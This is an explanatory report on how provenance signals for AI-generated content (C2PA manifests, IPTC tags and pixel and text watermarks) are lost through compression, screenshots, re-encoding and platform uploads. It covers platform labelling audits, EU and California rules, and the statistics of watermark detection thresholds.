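# Whether Provenance Signals for AI Outputs Survive Compression, Re-encoding, Transcription and Format Conversion

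## What happens to a file between the AI tool and the reader

Companies that run AI systems mark the pictures, videos, recordings and texts those systems produce so that people can later find out where they came from. Such a mark is a provenance signal, a term that covers anything in, attached to or recorded about a piece of content that shows its origin. Phones, social platforms and messaging apps shrink, compress, convert and copy files on their way to the reader to save storage and bandwidth, not to hide anything. This handling rewrites the file, often several times, and what happens to a signal depends largely on which part of the file it is in.

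A picture file has a container, a structure defined by a format such as PNG or JPEG. The container holds metadata, which is information about the picture such as its date or the software that made it, and compressed data, from which a program rebuilds the grid of pixels. The resolution is the size of that grid. Video and audio files are structured in much the same way. Plain text consists only of characters, with no container to hold metadata.

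### One picture on its way

According to OpenAI, a picture made in ChatGPT carries a watermark and Content Credentials. The watermark is a pattern hidden in the pixels that a matching detector can read. Content Credentials are signed metadata, called a C2PA manifest, in the format of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The manifest's digital signature covers a short digest of the file's contents, so the software has to sign after the pixels have their final values. If a pixel changes afterwards, the digest no longer matches.

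Saving the picture to a phone copies the file byte for byte, so the container, metadata, resolution, compressed data and both signals stay unchanged.

When the owner posts the file, the platform's servers typically decode it into pixels, scale them down to several standard sizes and compress each size afresh, as JPEG or a newer format such as WebP, so readers rarely receive the file that ChatGPT made. If the original measured 1,536 by 1,024 pixels and the platform's widest version is 1,080 pixels across, readers get 1,080 by 720, just under half the pixels. The new files contain the old metadata only if the platform's software copies them over. Platforms differ in how they treat AI content, and *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, reports significant gaps in their labelling as of March 2026.

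JPEG compression damages watermarks by rounding the values that carry them. It splits the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mix of 64 patterns, from coarse to fine. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds to the nearest whole number, generally using larger steps for the fine patterns, which people hardly see. Suppose the step is 10 and a watermark has raised one strength from 11 to 14. Both values are stored as 1 and come back as 10 when a program opens the file, so the change is lost. If the watermark had raised the strength from 14 to 17, the values would come back as 10 and 20, and the change would be larger than intended. A watermark consists of many such changes, so compression removes some and alters the size of others. The rounding can't be undone because the file no longer holds the original values.

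A friend downloads the platform's copy and sends it on through a messaging app. If she sends it as a photo, the app usually shrinks it, compresses it again and writes another new container. Many apps also let her send it as a document, which leaves its bytes unchanged. Repeating a compression at the same settings changes little, because the values are already multiples of the rounding step. Changing the size or settings causes new rounding, as normally happens when a picture passes from one company's app to another's.

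The recipient takes a screenshot. His phone captures what is on the display, including any buttons, at the display's resolution. It saves this as a new file whose metadata describe a screenshot taken on that phone at that time. Nothing from the earlier container carries over. Many phones save screenshots as PNG, a lossless format, so the file can seem undamaged even though the picture has already lost detail twice. The pixels still derive from the original image, so they contain whatever remains of the watermark.

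Finally, he crops out the buttons and posts the result on a second platform, which resizes and compresses it again. By then the picture has gone through three lossy compressions, up to four resizings and a crop, and its container has no connection to the one OpenAI signed.

### Copying, compressing, converting, re-recording

These operations do quite different things to a file, although all of them can be called "sharing". The differences hold for sound, video and text as well.

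| Operation | Everyday examples | The content itself | Container and metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lossless copying | Saving a download; sending a picture as a document | Identical | Identical |
| Lossy compression | Uploading a photo or video; sending a voice message | Loses fine detail for good | Usually new |
| Format conversion | PNG to JPEG; WAV to MP3; Word file to plain text | Identical or degraded, depending on the formats | New; metadata survive only if the software copies them |
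| Change of medium | Photographing a screen; printing and scanning; recording a loudspeaker; transcribing speech | A fresh recording or transcript | Gone |

The categories overlap, since turning a PNG into a JPEG is both a conversion and a lossy compression. They are still worth distinguishing, because converting a PNG to lossless WebP changes no pixels but can drop all the metadata.

A change of medium damages provenance signals more than the other three changes do. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary rulebook for AI companies, uses the term "analog hole" for content that leaves digital form and then returns to it, as when somebody films a screen. Staff at the EBU, the alliance of European public broadcasters, have seen Google's detector miss the watermark in a photo of a screen that showed a Google AI picture. This is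 an anecdote, so it doesn't show how often the detector fails. Transcription keeps the wording but discards the sound, so it removes a watermark in a synthetic voice, while a watermark in the choice of words may survive.

### Where each signal lives

Signed metadata sit in the file's container, beside the content. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes them from older unsigned metadata, such as the Exif data in a camera photo, which anyone can easily edit. Editing signed metadata breaks the signature, and the check fails visibly. But the signature doesn't prevent loss. When an app writes a new container without the manifest, no signature remains to check. According to OpenAI, everyday actions such as taking a screenshot or converting a file remove Content Credentials.

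A watermark is part of the pixels, sound or wording, so changing the container doesn't damage it. It lasts as long as the content stays close enough to what the company released. OpenAI designs its watermarks to withstand common changes, which can include light edits, cropping and screenshots, but warns that heavy cropping, file compression, substantial paraphrasing or translation can make them undetectable. Watermarks also hold much less information than a manifest, which can record which tool made a file, when, and what happened to it afterwards. A watermark holds at most a short payload, such as an identifying number, and may show only that it is present.

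Text has no pixels to adjust, so it needs a different kind of watermark from images. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method used in the company's model Claude. A language model chooses each next word from a list of candidates, and often two of them, such as "overcast" and "grey", would do equally well. Ordinarily a random number determines the choice. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine it, and somebody who has the key can later test whether a passage follows the key's pattern more often than would be expected by chance. The method adds no hidden characters, so the watermark is copied whenever the words are copied and pasted.

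Forensic detectors look for traces that nobody added on purpose. The chipmaker Nvidia offers a video detector that searches for statistical and frequency patterns common in AI-generated footage. Such traces can lie in fine detail, which lossy compression discards first. Nvidia describes its signals as resilient to compression and re-encoding, but the EBU had mixed results with the demonstration version of the detector.

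Fingerprints and logs stay with the company. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the content, and a log is a stored copy of the output, usually text. Reposting a file doesn't damage these records, but handling can change the content enough that a newly computed code no longer matches the stored one. Records can also expire, because companies that sign the European Commission's Code and keep logs have to limit how long they keep them.

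### Error rates and silent failure

The true positive rate is the share of marked or AI-generated items that a check correctly flags. The false positive rate is the share of unmarked or human-made items that it wrongly flags. Most detectors produce a score, and whoever runs them picks the threshold above which an item is flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so readers can learn very little from a true positive rate quoted without its false positive rate.

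When few pictures carry a watermark, even a small false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose 10,000 of a million pictures are marked, and a detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 9,000 marked pictures and 9,900 unmarked ones. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the false alarms drop to 990. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining SynthID*, gives this problem of scale as the reason Google runs its image detector at well under 1%. However, a stricter threshold also makes the detector miss a watermark after fewer rounds of compression.

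Losing a provenance signal is usually a silent failure, meaning that the checker gets the same answer as for content that never had one. OpenAI's developer guide *Content provenance* gives a sample result in which C2PA is "detected" and the watermark is "not_detected". A photo from an ordinary camera should also get "not_detected" for the watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists several reasons why Claude's output may come back without a detectable mark, including translation, heavy editing, short passages and metadata lost when somebody re-saves a file.

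### Who marks what in late 2026

The most widespread watermark is Google DeepMind's SynthID. It marks images, video, audio and text, using a different technique for text, and Rijo reports that by May 2026 it was in more than 100 billion images and videos. OpenAI now puts SynthID into images and audio from ChatGPT and its API, and adds Content Credentials to the images. It has discontinued its video generator, Sora. Google's *SynthID Detector* describes a partnership with Nvidia to watermark videos that Nvidia's Cosmos model generates on one of Nvidia's own sites. This does not imply that video from other software running on Nvidia chips is watermarked.

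Meta's *Video invisible watermarking at scale* (2025) describes the company's own invisible watermarks, which help it detect AI-generated videos, verify who posted a video first and identify the tool used to make it. Meta's watermark for images is called Content Seal. According to a Reuters story carried by GDN Online, Meta states on its website that every image from its Muse Image generator contains this watermark. The EBU reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, combines C2PA metadata with its own invisible watermarks.

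Text marks are the newest of these signals. Anthropic uses a version of Google's published SynthID-Text method and says it applies the mark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it to one region. OpenAI developed a separate method, textGrain, which marks ChatGPT's text in the EU and which API customers anywhere can turn on. Anthropic attaches Content Credentials to picture files that Claude produces but mentions no watermark in the pixels, so a screenshot would lose the only mark the company describes for these pictures.

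These systems do not detect one another's marks by default. Anthropic and Google mark text with the same method but different keys, so a check with Anthropic's key cannot recognise text from Google's models.

### What European law requires

Much of this marking, especially text watermarking, is done to comply with Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act. It requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial, using technical solutions that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Commission explains that systems already on the market before that date had until 2 December. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that the European Parliament and the Council adopted in July, gave them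 the extra time. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, specifies that the deferral covered only this marking duty, not the Act's other transparency rules. The grace period is now over, and Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Code of Practice, published on 10 June 2026, expresses the article in engineering terms. Signing is voluntary, but the legal duty applies to companies whether or not they sign. By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the part for AI providers. The European Commission's examples include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Nvidia is not on the list.

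Signatories must mark images, audio, video and text inside a structured file such as a PDF with at least two layers, digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. The Code does not specify a metadata format, but IPTC considers C2PA the only one that meets the description. Free-form text needs only the watermark because it cannot carry metadata, and texts shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 English words) need no watermark. One layer is also enough for certain closed products whose output cannot leave them. Signatories may add fingerprints and logs, but these cannot meet the requirement alone. Forensic detection is also optional because the drafters did not consider it mature enough.

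The robustness clause, Measure 3.3, gives a good list of the ordinary handling described above. Signatories must make their marking and detection withstand "typical processing operations", and the European Commission's text lists "(re)compression", screenshots, "change of file format", cropping, rescaling, "print-and-scan", pitch shifting, audio playback and recording, paraphrasing and "translation cycles".

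The Code sets no numerical pass mark. It calls for "a high level of reliability" and low error rates, and Measure 3.3 only requires that solutions "maintain intended performance levels" as far as technically feasible. The Code also doesn't specify how strong the compression or how deep the crop should be in a test. Until recognised benchmarks exist, Measure 4.2 has signatories test against internal benchmarks and industry best practice, under conditions that represent real-world use. One company could test a single light recompression and another could test three rounds with a crop in between, and both could report that they had tested robustness to compression. The quality requirements apply to all of a company's marks together, so a readable watermark can make up for a lost manifest. Free-form text has only one layer of marking, so no other mark can make up for its loss.

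## Signed metadata and what platforms do with it on upload

Signed metadata on AI content is usually a C2PA manifest. Between October 2025 and September 2026, journalists and researchers tested what social platforms do with these manifests. The platforms labelled a growing share of AI content, but most of the files they served no longer contained the original manifest.

### How software makes a manifest

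C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the coalition's technical specification, describes how a manifest comes about. When an image generator has finished a picture, its software goes through four steps:

1. It writes a set of statements, which C2PA calls assertions. They can cover which tool made the picture, when, and what edits followed. One of them can identify the picture as the output of an AI model.
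2. It computes a hash, a short digest of the file that changes completely if a single byte changes. The software stores this hash as another assertion, which C2PA calls a hard binding because it ties the manifest to one exact file.
3. It lists the assertions in a claim, with a hash of each, and signs the claim with a private key. A certificate shows whose key it is and lets anybody check the signature.
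4. It packs the assertions, claim and signature together as the manifest and embeds this in the picture file.

The signed metadata is built from existing standards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists CBOR for writing the data compactly, JUMBF for packaging it, COSE for the signature and X.509 for the certificates.

A program called a validator checks the manifest. It verifies the signature and the certificate, compares each assertion with its hash in the claim, then recomputes the hash of the file and compares it with the recorded one. If somebody has edited the manifest so that an AI picture appears to come from a camera, the edited assertion no longer matches its hash. Changing the hash in the claim to match would break the signature, and a convincing new signature would require a key with a trusted certificate. If somebody has changed the picture instead, the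 signature is still valid but the hash of the file no longer matches.

The hash can't cover every byte of the file, because it is stored in the manifest inside that file, and writing it there changes the bytes it was computed from. The software therefore leaves a stretch of the file, the "exclusion range", out of the hash. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the specification, objects that this range is not protected against tampering, and argues that a sound system should detect a change to any bit, including metadata outside the manifest. Since version 2.2 of the specification (May 2025), signing software may also exclude the sections that hold older kinds of metadata, so a caption or date stored there can change while the validator still reports a valid manifest. For AI marking this is a fairly small gap, because the hash still covers the picture itself.

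### The unsigned alternative

IPTC maintains a much simpler mark, a metadata field called Digital Source Type. Its value comes from a fixed vocabulary and can indicate that a generative model made the picture. Meta AI writes this field into the XMP header, a standard metadata block in media files. OpenAI and Google use the same vocabulary but put the value inside a signed manifest.

Like other unsigned metadata, the tag is easy to edit without a checker noticing, so a manifest is far better evidence.

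When a platform resizes a picture, though, the tag is easier to keep than the manifest. The platform can copy the tag into the new file without changing its meaning, but copying the manifest is no use because its hash belongs to the old file. C2PA calls a re-encoded or rescaled version a "rendition". Under its implementation guidance, changed content normally needs a new manifest with a new hard binding, and a shorter "update manifest" is enough only if the content has stayed the same. So a platform that serves a picture in five sizes and two formats would have to sign ten files. IPTC (2026), in its C2PA FAQ, advises news publishers to sign every version of a picture that their websites generate.

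### An error message, or nothing

If an editing program changes a picture but keeps the old manifest, the hash no longer matches and a validator reports an error. The error shows that the file has changed since signing but not how, since a forged face and a harmless recompression produce the same mismatch.

Platforms normally compress an uploaded picture into a new file without a manifest. The validator then reports only that it found no Content Credentials, with no indication that any were removed.

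A manifest can also arrive intact but produce no result. C2PA doesn't require a validator to support more than one version of the specification. If a manifest contains parts the validator doesn't support, the validator may skip them and process the rest, or treat the whole manifest as having unknown provenance. Both choices comply with the specification, so two compliant validators can report different results for the same file.

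Sometimes the signed metadata is missing before any upload. A reporter at The Decoder, a technology news site, saved a video from OpenAI's Sora in two ways. Sora's download button produced a file with Content Credentials. Right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced one without them, which the person saving the video would have no reason to notice.

### Why re-encoding loses the record

*Getting to the source*, a blog post by the forensic software vendor Magnet Forensics, argues that platforms build a new file without copying the old metadata into it, rather than deleting fields from the uploaded file. By this account, "scrubbing" and "stripping", the terms digital evidence investigators often use, misdescribe the process.

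In the company's example, YouTube's servers convert an uploaded video to the HEVC format in a MOV container and discard the upload. They then use the converted file to make a lower-resolution copy for streaming, in the AVC format and an MP4 container. Anyone who saves the streamed version with a third-party tool therefore gets a file two generations away from the original. At each generation, the encoder may copy some of the old metadata values, drop others, such as GPS coordinates, and add new ones.

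An older test fits this account. IPTC (2016) checked 15 social media sites and found that ten removed at least some metadata from pictures that users downloaded. In some cases the metadata disappeared only if the site rescaled the picture. Michael Steidl, then IPTC's managing director, suggested that the people responsible for quality at these sites might not know their software did this.

Even when metadata loss is a by-product of re-encoding, a company can avoid it, because its engineers choose what the encoder writes into the new file. They have a good reason not to copy everything, since a phone photo's metadata can include the coordinates of the owner's home. IPTC describes C2PA metadata as "removable by design" because many tools remove metadata legitimately and forcing it to persist could harm compatibility and users' control. But an encoder that drops GPS coordinates could still write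 a signed record that an AI tool made the picture. TikTok now attaches such records to files after processing them, so at least one very large platform has found this practical.

### Reading, labelling and passing on

A company that announces support for Content Credentials may mean that its software reads the manifest at upload, that it shows users a label, or that the file it serves still contains the manifest. A platform can do any one of these without the others.

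According to IPTC, LinkedIn puts a small "cr" pin on pictures with valid Content Credentials, and clicking the pin shows the tool used and the owner of the certificate. But the picture LinkedIn displays no longer contains the manifest, so users can't check the manifest in a validator. Anyone who saves the picture and posts it elsewhere passes on a file with no manifest.

Other platforms read the manifest but show nothing. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's content authenticity work and is a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. An outsider can't tell such a platform from one that ignores manifests.

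For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post reporters generated a video with Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials issued by OpenAI, and posted it to eight platforms with default settings. None of the platforms kept the credentials on the video or let users see them. Only YouTube gave any warning, a note in the video's description that read "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI. One clip can't establish a rate for any platform, but since all eight removed the credentials, the result is unlikely to be an exception.

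Google replied that Content Credentials are one part of its strategy and that adoption will take time. Andrew Jenks, C2PA's executive chair, said that users must have access to information about how content was made, and that the industry must keep developing its approaches. Meta, OpenAI, TikTok, Snapchat and X did not respond. Google, Meta, OpenAI and LinkedIn's owner Microsoft all sat on C2PA's steering committee at the time.

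### Indicator's two audits

In a larger test over three weeks in autumn 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, all of which have promised to label such content. The platforms labelled 169 of the posts, about a third. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled AI videos only if they were made with its in-app tool.

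Meta, Pinterest and TikTok declined to comment on the record. In background conversations, they did not dispute the findings and described labelling as a work in progress. Google, LinkedIn and OpenAI did not answer. Parsons acknowledged that display on platforms was inconsistent but expected it to increase in the coming months.

In March 2026 Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 14% (15 of 105 images) and was the only one of the five platforms that had not improved since October. Google was also adding C2PA metadata to its output more consistently.

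IPTC's account of the March results explains much of the pattern:

- LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta. Meta AI wrote only the unsigned tag, and LinkedIn apparently read only C2PA.
- Pinterest read both kinds of metadata, so it caught Meta's files as well as OpenAI's, but it missed Google's. Google and OpenAI used different versions of the C2PA specification, and Pinterest's software did not handle the more complex assertions in Google's manifests.
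- Instagram recognised some of Meta's files. IPTC inferred that it examined the tag but not C2PA, although Meta sits on the steering committee.

LinkedIn and Pinterest thus got the same score for different reasons. If Indicator used the three companies' tools about equally, a platform that missed all of one company's files and no others would label 67% of the images. A LinkedIn user would have seen a label on practically every OpenAI image in the test and on no Meta image, so such a score doesn't mean that any given AI image has a two-in-three chance of a label.

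Indicator also found that the outcome depended on the upload device. A likely reason is that a platform's phone app may compress a file before sending it, while a browser on a computer sends the original. Compression would then remove the manifest before the platform's servers could read it.

IPTC advises AI companies to write both the manifest and the tag, which would avoid several of these mismatches without any platform changing its software. Brendan Quinn, who now runs IPTC, puts more of the blame on the platforms. He told Indicator that they had the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and lacked only the will. The coalition can't make platforms adopt the standard. Its white paper says that it defines how tools must write and verify Content Credentials, but not how companies implement the specification in practice (C2PA, 2025).

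Both audits counted labels, so they don't show how many manifests survived. An unlabelled post could mean that the file lost its manifest on the way, that the platform never checked for one, or that the platform read the manifest but displayed no label.

### What the downloaded files contained

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested both labels and downloaded files. On 21 September 2026 they asked ten AI tools for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down the street. Not every tool could make both, so they got 17 files. Before uploading the files, they checked each one with a metadata viewer, the official Content Credentials checker, OpenAI's verification tool and Google's check for SynthID. Fifteen carried a machine-readable signal. The other two, from the video company Luma, had only a visible watermark.

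They then posted the files publicly on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube from an empty account, waited 24 hours, and found automatic labels on 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%. The table shows their results beside Indicator's from March.

| Platform | Labelled, March 2026 | Labelled, September 2026 | Record in the file the platform serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 14 of 17 | Most original signals gone (videos) |
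| LinkedIn | 67% | – | C2PA manifest gone (pictures, July 2026) |
| Pinterest | 67% | – | – |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 | TikTok's own C2PA record |
| X | – | 7 of 17 | Most original signals gone (images) |
| YouTube | Roughly half | 5 of 8 | C2PA data in some files |

Instagram's large jump may partly reflect the tests' use of different tools in different proportions. However, it labelled every Google and OpenAI file in September, so it may have started to read more than the unsigned tag. Not every label comes from metadata. YouTube labelled the Luma video and Instagram labelled the Luma image, though the researchers could find no machine-readable signal in either. YouTube had introduced an internal detection system in May.

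Platforms also failed to label some files with intact manifests. TikTok says it uses C2PA metadata to detect AI content, and it labelled the files from Google and Grok. It labelled neither of the OpenAI files, though both had verifiable manifests. X labelled files from Google, OpenAI, Runway and its own Grok but none from Adobe or CapCut, although all six tools had attached C2PA data. The test used only one or two files per tool, so it can't show why some files went unlabelled.

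Before deleting the posts, the researchers downloaded what the platforms allowed: videos from Instagram, images from X, and everything from TikTok. For YouTube, they used the download function for creators' own uploads. They ran the same four checks on these copies and found that most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools detect. Google's tool looks for the SynthID watermark, which is in the pixels and so does not depend on the container.

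When TikTok labelled a video as AI-generated, it consistently attached a record of that label to the file, both as ordinary metadata and as Content Credentials. TikTok creates this record itself, and it is not the AI company's manifest. The next platform can read it to learn that TikTok classed the video as AI-generated. The OpenAI files that TikTok failed to recognise got no label and therefore no record. The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026) reports that TikTok had taken a seat on the coalition's steering committee that July.

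In these tests the researchers uploaded files straight from the AI tools. Many real posts contain files that passed through other apps first, and labels are rarer on them. In a sample of 400 posts found with keywords such as "flood" and "war", Rijsbosch and colleagues identified 43 deepfakes, of which only 14 (33%) carried a platform label. Some of the unlabeled deepfakes probably came from tools that add no signal, and others may have lost theirs in an earlier app or through deliberate removal, but these causes can't be separated in this sample.

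### What the law requires of platforms

The EU's marking duty applies to companies that provide AI systems. Very large platforms come under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, which requires them to reduce systemic risks. It lists prominent markings on realistic AI content as one possible measure, which Rijsbosch and colleagues read as a clear expectation but not a direct obligation. The European Commission's 2024 election guidelines recommend that platforms keep labels attached when users re-share content, but this recommendation concerns visible labels and does not require anyone to preserve a manifest.

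China adopted its Measures for the Identification of AI-Generated and Synthetic Content in 2025. Indicator reported in March that rules on AI labels had passed or were about to take effect in India, South Korea and Vietnam, among other places.

California addresses the loss of metadata in AB 853, which its legislature passed in 2025 and revised with AB 2713. The governor signed the revision on 30 September 2026. The duties begin on 1 January 2027. According to PolicyRisk's *California AB 853*, they apply to public-facing social media, file-sharing, mass messaging and stand-alone search services with more than two million unique monthly users.

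The final wording, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), requires platforms to detect whether content carries provenance data. They must clearly show users whether the data identify the content as AI-generated or as captured by a camera, and name the system or device where applicable. They must also let users inspect the data on the platform, through a link to another site, or as a download. A platform may not, "to the extent technically feasible, knowingly strip" system provenance data or digital signatures from content that people upload to it, view on it or download from it.

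AB 2713 adds the ban on stripping data from downloads. The earlier wording, in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*, covered only content uploaded to or distributed on a platform. AB 853 also let a platform meet the inspection duty by letting users download the content with its data attached. Copyright owners feared that this would make piracy easier, according to the legislative analyses that CalMatters (2026) publishes, so the download option now covers only the data, in a format that people can't easily attach to unrelated content. The law does not require platforms to keep or display personal information, so they can still remove GPS coordinates. Each violation of the Act carries a civil penalty of $5,000.

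The reach of the ban depends largely on the words "knowingly strip". A platform could argue, much as Magnet Forensics does, that it strips nothing when it encodes a new file. The ban would then cover very little, because most manifests are lost through re-encoding. Now that test results have been published, a large platform would also find it hard to claim it didn't know that re-encoding removes manifests. The specification allows one manifest to refer to another, so a platform could sign its resized copy and point back to the AI company's original record. TikTok's practice suggests that signing at this scale is possible. But the Act lets platforms satisfy the inspection duty with a display or a link, and a company might argue that it can't reasonably do more for a file in ten sizes. The wording does not settle the point, and nobody can test it in court before the duties begin.

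The duties also apply only to data that comply with or are interoperable with widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. C2PA manifests should qualify, and IPTC's tag plausibly does too, since IPTC is a long-standing standards body. A platform that currently reads only one of the two may therefore have to read both.

Even if platforms complied strictly, they would protect only the records that reach them. A screenshot of a labelled post has no manifest, so the next platform it is uploaded to has nothing to preserve.

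## How a watermark detector decides and why a damaged mark goes undetected

Resizing and compression damage a watermark, so a detector can't depend on finding an exact copy. It computes a score, which is normally higher when a watermark is present, and compares the score with a threshold its operator set in advance.

The operator chooses the threshold so that very few unmarked items reach it. This is a statistical test in which the detector treats an item as unmarked unless its score would be very unlikely for unmarked content. Damage lowers the scores of marked items, and the detector gives any that fall below the threshold the same result as unmarked items.

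In some systems, the score is the number of payload bits that match a known message. Google DeepMind's image watermark instead has a separate output for detection and recovers the payload as a second task (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, *SynthID-Image*, 2025).

### An example with 48 bits

In *The Stable Signature* (2023), Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues adjusted an image generator so that all its pictures carried the same 48-bit message. To check a picture, the detector uses a neural network to read 48 bits from it, then counts how many match that message.

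The network returns 48 bits for any picture, marked or not. If the picture is unmarked, each bit should match by chance half the time, like a coin toss, which gives 24 matches on average. Of the 2⁴⁸ possible results of 48 tosses, 87,825,941 have at least 41 matches. Dividing the second number by the first gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 10 million. Requiring only 40 matches would raise it to 1.7 in a million, so 41 is the lowest threshold that meets the researchers' target of one in a million. (*FreqMark* (2024) gives 5 in 100 million for the same threshold, which is the probability of 42 matches or more.)

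For watermarked images, the result depends on bit accuracy, the share of payload bits the network decodes correctly. The table's figures are based on the assumption that errors are independent and equally likely in every bit.

| Bit accuracy | At least 41 of 48 bits match | All 48 bits match |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Practically always | 62% |
| 95% | 99.8% | 8.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 23% | 0.002% |
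| 50% (unmarked) | 0.00003% | Practically never |

Detection drops steeply between 90% and 80% because the average number of matches falls from 43 to 38, which is below the threshold. Because the detector only answers yes or no, a picture with 40 matches gets the same "not detected" result as one with 24, even though fewer than two in a million unmarked pictures would have 40 or more matches.

Comparing a picture with more messages requires a stricter threshold, because each comparison is another chance of a false match. To tell 1,000 users apart at the same overall false positive rate, Fernandez and colleagues needed 44 matching bits. At 90% bit accuracy, that would cut detection from 90% to 47%. A detector also needs a stricter threshold when it tries several ways of reading one picture, for example after undoing possible rotations. *Made to Measure* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) divides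 the permitted false positive rate among the attempts. With a 100-bit payload and a limit of one in a million, the threshold is 74 matching bits for a single attempt and 76 for each of ten attempts.

A longer payload makes detection easier if bit accuracy stays the same. At 80% bit accuracy, 94% of pictures with a 100-bit payload would reach the threshold of 74 matches, compared with 23% in the 48-bit example, even though both tests keep false positives below one in a million. Little can therefore be inferred about detection from bit accuracy without the payload length and the threshold.

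### Reading the whole payload

The matching test works only if the checker knows which message to expect. If the message is a different identifying number for each picture, the checker may have to read every bit correctly to look up the right record. This is much harder, as the last column of the table shows.

Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, tested a 256-bit watermark called PixelSeal at a fairly faint setting. After one ordinary JPEG compression, 98.8% of its bits were still right and every picture passed the matching test, but all 256 bits were right in only 31.8% of pictures.

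If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been even lower, about 4.5%. The errors were evidently concentrated in some pictures, leaving others with none. This clustering can also lower the detection rate. If half of all pictures keep every bit and the other half keep 80%, the average bit accuracy is 90%, but the 48-bit test detects only about 61% of the pictures. It would detect 90% of them if the errors were spread evenly across all pictures.

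Designers can make the payload easier to recover with an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits computed from the message. The simplest code repeats each bit three times, and the detector takes a majority vote. This corrects one error in each group of three, but 48 bits then hold only a 16-bit message.

More efficient codes use only certain bit strings, called codewords, that differ from each other in many positions. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) state in *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* that if any two codewords differ in at least *d* positions, the decoder can correct up to (*d* − 1)/2 errors, rounded down. The damaged string is then still closer to the right codeword than to any other. A minimum distance of 11 therefore allows five corrections. With independent errors and 95% bit accuracy, the decoder would recover a 100-bit codeword 62% of the time with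 five corrections and 0.6% of the time without correction. At 90% bit accuracy, it would succeed only 6% of the time even with five corrections.

Error correction leaves less room for the payload. Adobe's open watermark TrustMark, in the mode that Kazempourradi and colleagues tested, uses 100 bits to carry a 61-bit payload. Error correction is also a poor test of whether a watermark is present, because an unmarked picture can produce bits that lie near a valid codeword. When the researchers checked four versions of each unmarked picture, TrustMark's decoder reported a codeword in at least one version for 5.9% to 15.3% of the pictures, depending on the TrustMark variant. They found no false matches when they compared the same readings with the expected payload.

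### Training against damage

Most recent image watermarks rely on two neural networks, an encoder that adds the mark and a decoder that reads it. Cao and colleagues describe HiDDeN, from 2018, as the pioneering system of this kind. Training repeats four steps:

1. The encoder adds a faint pattern representing a random message to a picture.
2. The training program distorts the marked picture, for example by cropping or compressing it.
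3. The decoder tries to read the message from the distorted picture.
4. The program computes a penalty for wrong bits and another for visible changes to the original, then adjusts both networks slightly to reduce the total.

The encoder learns patterns that survive the simulated distortions, and the decoder learns to read what is left of them. Fernandez and colleagues used a simpler version of this training before adjusting the image generator. They kept only the decoder afterwards, so they left out the penalty for visible changes and just capped the strength of the pattern. They cropped or shrank some pictures to 30% or 70% of their area, then compressed about half of all the pictures as JPEG at quality 50 or 80.

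JPEG's rounding complicates the last step. The program has to calculate how a small change in a pixel would affect the penalty, but after rounding, most small changes have no effect. The researchers worked around this by giving the decoder pictures that had been through actual JPEG compression, then calculating the adjustments as if there had been no compression.

A stronger pattern survives more handling but is easier to see, and a longer message leaves less of the pattern for each bit. Gowal and colleagues call this the robustness-quality-payload trade-off. It is worst for pictures with little detail to hide a pattern in, such as logos with a few uniform colours. They point out that a company can improve the overall balance by not marking such pictures at all. An unmarked logo would then test negative however it had been handled.

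### Why losses don't simply multiply

Multiplying pass rates to predict how many watermarked pictures pass the test after repeated compression would be valid only if each compression were an independent trial. In that case, a 90% pass rate after one compression would fall to 81% after two and 73% after three.

Multiplying the detection rates for separate steps can greatly overestimate detection after all of them, because a mark can be detected even when it is damaged, and later steps add to that damage. Suppose each of two compressions flips a random tenth of a watermark's 48 bits. Either one alone leaves 90% bit accuracy and about 90% detection, so multiplying predicts about 81% detection after both. In fact, bit accuracy falls to 82%, since the second compression flips a few bits back, and detection falls to about 35%.

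It can also be too pessimistic. *Tamper-evident Image using JPEG Fixed Points* (2025) reports an experiment with a million image blocks, in which repeated JPEG compression at the same settings changed the blocks less each time and eventually not at all. Once an image reaches that point, compressing it again at those settings does no further damage to the watermark.

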